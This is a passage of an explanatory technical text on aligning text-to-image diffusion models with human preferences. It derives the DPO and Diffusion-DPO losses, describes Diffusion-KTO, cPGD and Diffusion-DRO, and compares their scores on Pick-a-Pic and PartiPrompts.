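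DPO starts from the same goal as reinforcement learning, with β as the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original generator. Let p_ref(x | c) be the probability that the original generator makes image x for prompt c. The generator that best meets the goal has the probabilities

p*(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) × e^(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

where Z(c) makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

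r(x, c) = β log(p*(x | c) / p_ref(x | c)) + β log Z(c)

This is the implicit reward. It is higher for images that the trained generator makes more often than the original did. Two images in a comparison share a prompt, so β log Z(c) cancels out, just as the offset k(c) does for an ordinary reward model. Putting the remaining terms into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β log(p_θ(x_w | c) / p_ref(x_w | c)) − β log(p_θ(x_l | c) / p_ref(x_l | c)))

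Here p_θ belongs to the generator in training. The comparisons now change the generator's own weights, so it serves as its own reward model.

Diffusion models need one more change, because they can reach the same image by many paths and adding up the probabilities of all of them is impractical. Diffusion-DPO instead minimises an upper bound on the loss that involves only one randomly chosen step at a time, and uses the denoising error at that step in place of the log probability (summarised in Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026, *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*).

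Let e_θ(x) be the squared error of the generator in training when it predicts the noise in a noisy copy of image x, and let e_ref(x) be the error of a frozen copy of the original. The loss is

L = −log σ(B × [(e_ref(x_w) − e_θ(x_w)) − (e_ref(x_l) − e_θ(x_l))])

where B combines β, the number of steps and a weight for the chosen step. As *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, the loss depends on how much the generator has improved on the preferred image compared with the rejected one. Suppose its error has fallen by 0.0005 on the preferred image and risen by 0.0003 on the rejected image. If B is 1,000, the gap is 0.8 and the loss is 0.37, as in the earlier example of an ordinary reward model.

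The loss would be the same if the error had risen by 0.0010 on the preferred image and by 0.0018 on the rejected one. The generator can therefore lower the loss while its error rises on both images. Jiang and colleagues showed this risk on an artificial dataset of points in eight clusters, half of them labelled good and half bad. The model trained with Diffusion-DPO moved away from the ideal distribution, and with longer training it overfitted and its outputs became less varied.

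### Diffusion-KTO: learning from likes and dislikes

Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, developed a method for binary labels. Diffusion-KTO maximises the average of

U(w × (β log(p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) / p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t)) − Q_ref))

where w is 1 for a liked image and −1 for a disliked one. The term with the logarithm is the implicit reward from DPO, applied to one step from the noisier image x_t to the cleaner image x_{t−1}. Q_ref is a reference point, which Li and colleagues estimate as the average implicit reward over a batch of unrelated examples, or as zero if that average is negative. It plays the role of the second image in a comparison. Training raises the implicit reward of liked images above the reference point and lowers that of disliked images below it.

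With single images, β log Z(c) no longer cancels, and Diffusion-KTO leaves it out. The implicit reward is therefore relative to what the original generator makes for the same prompt. Since the probabilities of all images for a prompt must sum to one, the generator can't make every image more likely, even if people would like them all. So even when people label images by an absolute standard, the generator trained on those labels can't be used to measure quality on an absolute scale.

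The function U determines how strongly each label counts. Li and colleagues tried three versions and got the best results with the logistic function σ. They motivate this choice with prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. The table shows the slope of each function, where z is the input to U. A negative z means that the generator's current behavior conflicts with the label.

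| z | log σ(z) | σ(z) | −log σ(−z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Labels that contradict the generator most strongly have the most influence under log σ(z), the function behind DPO, and almost none under σ(z). Li and colleagues say this makes training with σ(z) more robust to noisy or contradictory labels. However, the generator also learns little from correct labels that strongly contradict it.

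Related differences appeared in a small experiment with artificial two-dimensional data. The model trained with log σ(z) avoided the bad examples so strongly that it moved away from the good ones too. The model trained with −log σ(−z) stayed close to the good examples but still produced some bad ones.

### Comparisons of the two methods

For their main experiment, Li and colleagues made like and dislike labels from Pick-a-Pic's comparisons instead of collecting them directly. They counted an image as liked if it had won at least once and as disliked otherwise, which gave 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images. Like other labels made from wins and losses, these don't show whether an image is good in itself. A stricter rule, which required an image to win every comparison, worked less well. During training, they drew 80 percent of examples from the liked images.

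The experiment compares two ways to learn from the same human choices. It shows that a generator can learn from these choices without a record of which images people compared, but it does not show whether developers should collect likes or comparisons.

Human judges preferred images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with Diffusion-KTO over images from the released Diffusion-DPO version 69 percent of the time, and over images from a version fine-tuned only on the preferred images 72 percent of the time. The second result suggests that training on the disliked images helped. The study collected 300 responses in total on 100 prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

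Automatic scorers favoured Diffusion-KTO less clearly. On average across five scorers, its images beat those from Diffusion-DPO 64 percent of the time on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the source of the training data, but 57 percent on HPDv2 prompts and 54 percent on PartiPrompts, another public prompt set.

In 2026, Jiang and colleagues tested released versions of both generators against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows how often each scorer gave the trained generator's image the higher score.

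| Scorer | Diffusion-DPO, Pick-a-Pic | Diffusion-KTO, Pick-a-Pic | Diffusion-DPO, PartiPrompts | Diffusion-KTO, PartiPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 76.4 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| HPSv2 | 67.7 | 78.1 | 64.8 | 78.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.3 | 76.2 | 64.5 | 71.9 |
| Aesthetic score | 65.1 | 68.6 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| CLIP | 55.9 | 58.5 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ImageReward | 60.6 | 75.0 | 61.0 | 71.3 |

Diffusion-KTO won 69.9 percent of the time on average, and Diffusion-DPO won 63.8 percent. Diffusion-DPO was ahead on PickScore, perhaps because Diffusion-DPO and PickScore both learned from Pick-a-Pic comparisons with a form of the Bradley–Terry loss. However, when Li and colleagues compared the two generators' images directly on Pick-a-Pic prompts, Diffusion-KTO's images had the higher PickScore 61.8 percent of the time. Different teams trained the two generators with their own settings, so neither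 test can isolate the effect of the objective. The ranking also may not hold for generators newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Splitting pairs into separate sets of good and bad images also risks teaching the generator to avoid subjects that happen to be common among the bad images. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* gives the example that Diffusion-KTO may teach the generator to avoid cats if many of the disliked images show them. Paired data offers some protection, because both images in a pair usually show a cat when the prompt is for a cat.

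### Training without human pairs

Jiang and colleagues go further in separating good images from bad ones. Their method, cPGD, fine-tunes one copy of the generator on preferred images and another on rejected images, using the ordinary denoising loss. The two copies meet only when the generator makes a picture. At each step, the combined prediction is

ε_ref + s × (ε₊ − ε₋)

where ε_ref, ε₊ and ε₋ are the noise predictions of the original generator, the copy trained on preferred images and the copy trained on rejected images. The constant s sets the strength. Anything that the two copies learned equally from both sets cancels in the subtraction. Jiang and colleagues took both sets from Pick-a-Pic's pairs, but cPGD could use any collection of good and bad images.

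On the measures in the previous table, cPGD beat the original version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 68.8 percent of comparisons, a rate between those of Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO. With the larger generator SDXL, cPGD won 70.8 percent of the time and Diffusion-DPO won 65.2 percent. cPGD generates images more slowly because each step needs predictions from three networks. Jiang and colleagues also trained a single network to imitate the combined predictions, which avoids the slowdown.

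Diffusion-DRO, the method in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, uses only good examples. The paper argues that pairs often teach little, because two good images both meet the user's wishes and two bad ones offer nothing to imitate. Diffusion-DRO trains a second copy of the generator to reduce

‖ε − ε_φ(x̄_t)‖² − ‖ε_θ(x_t) − ε_φ(x_t)‖²

where x̄_t is a noisy copy of a good example, ε is the noise in it, and x_t is a noisy image from the current generator. The predictions ε_φ and ε_θ come from the second copy and the current generator. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on good images. The second rewards the copy for disagreeing with the current generator on that generator's own images, which take the place of rejected ones. After a set number of updates, the copy replaces the current generator and the process continues. A threshold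 stops the loss from widening the difference indefinitely.

PickScore scored the results higher than those of existing methods more than 70 percent of the time. People may still have to supply the good examples, for instance by voting on images and keeping the highest-ranked ones.

Developers can also make pairs whose order they know in advance. *ReinDriveGen* gave a video generator a guide picture for every frame, every second frame or every fourth frame. Vehicles look worse when the guide pictures are further apart, so crops of the same vehicle in the same frame form ordered pairs without human judgement. *InstructEngine* (2025) adds preference information to written prompts and generates images to match.

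A reward model can supply its own training pairs. The 4,000 pairs in the second training stage of the Thinking Reward Model came from images that its first-stage version had already scored, according to *Think Before You Score*. The researchers ranked the images in each pair by these scores and sorted the pairs into easy, medium and hard by the gap between the two scores. The pairs may therefore have added less new human judgement than 4,000 human comparisons would have.
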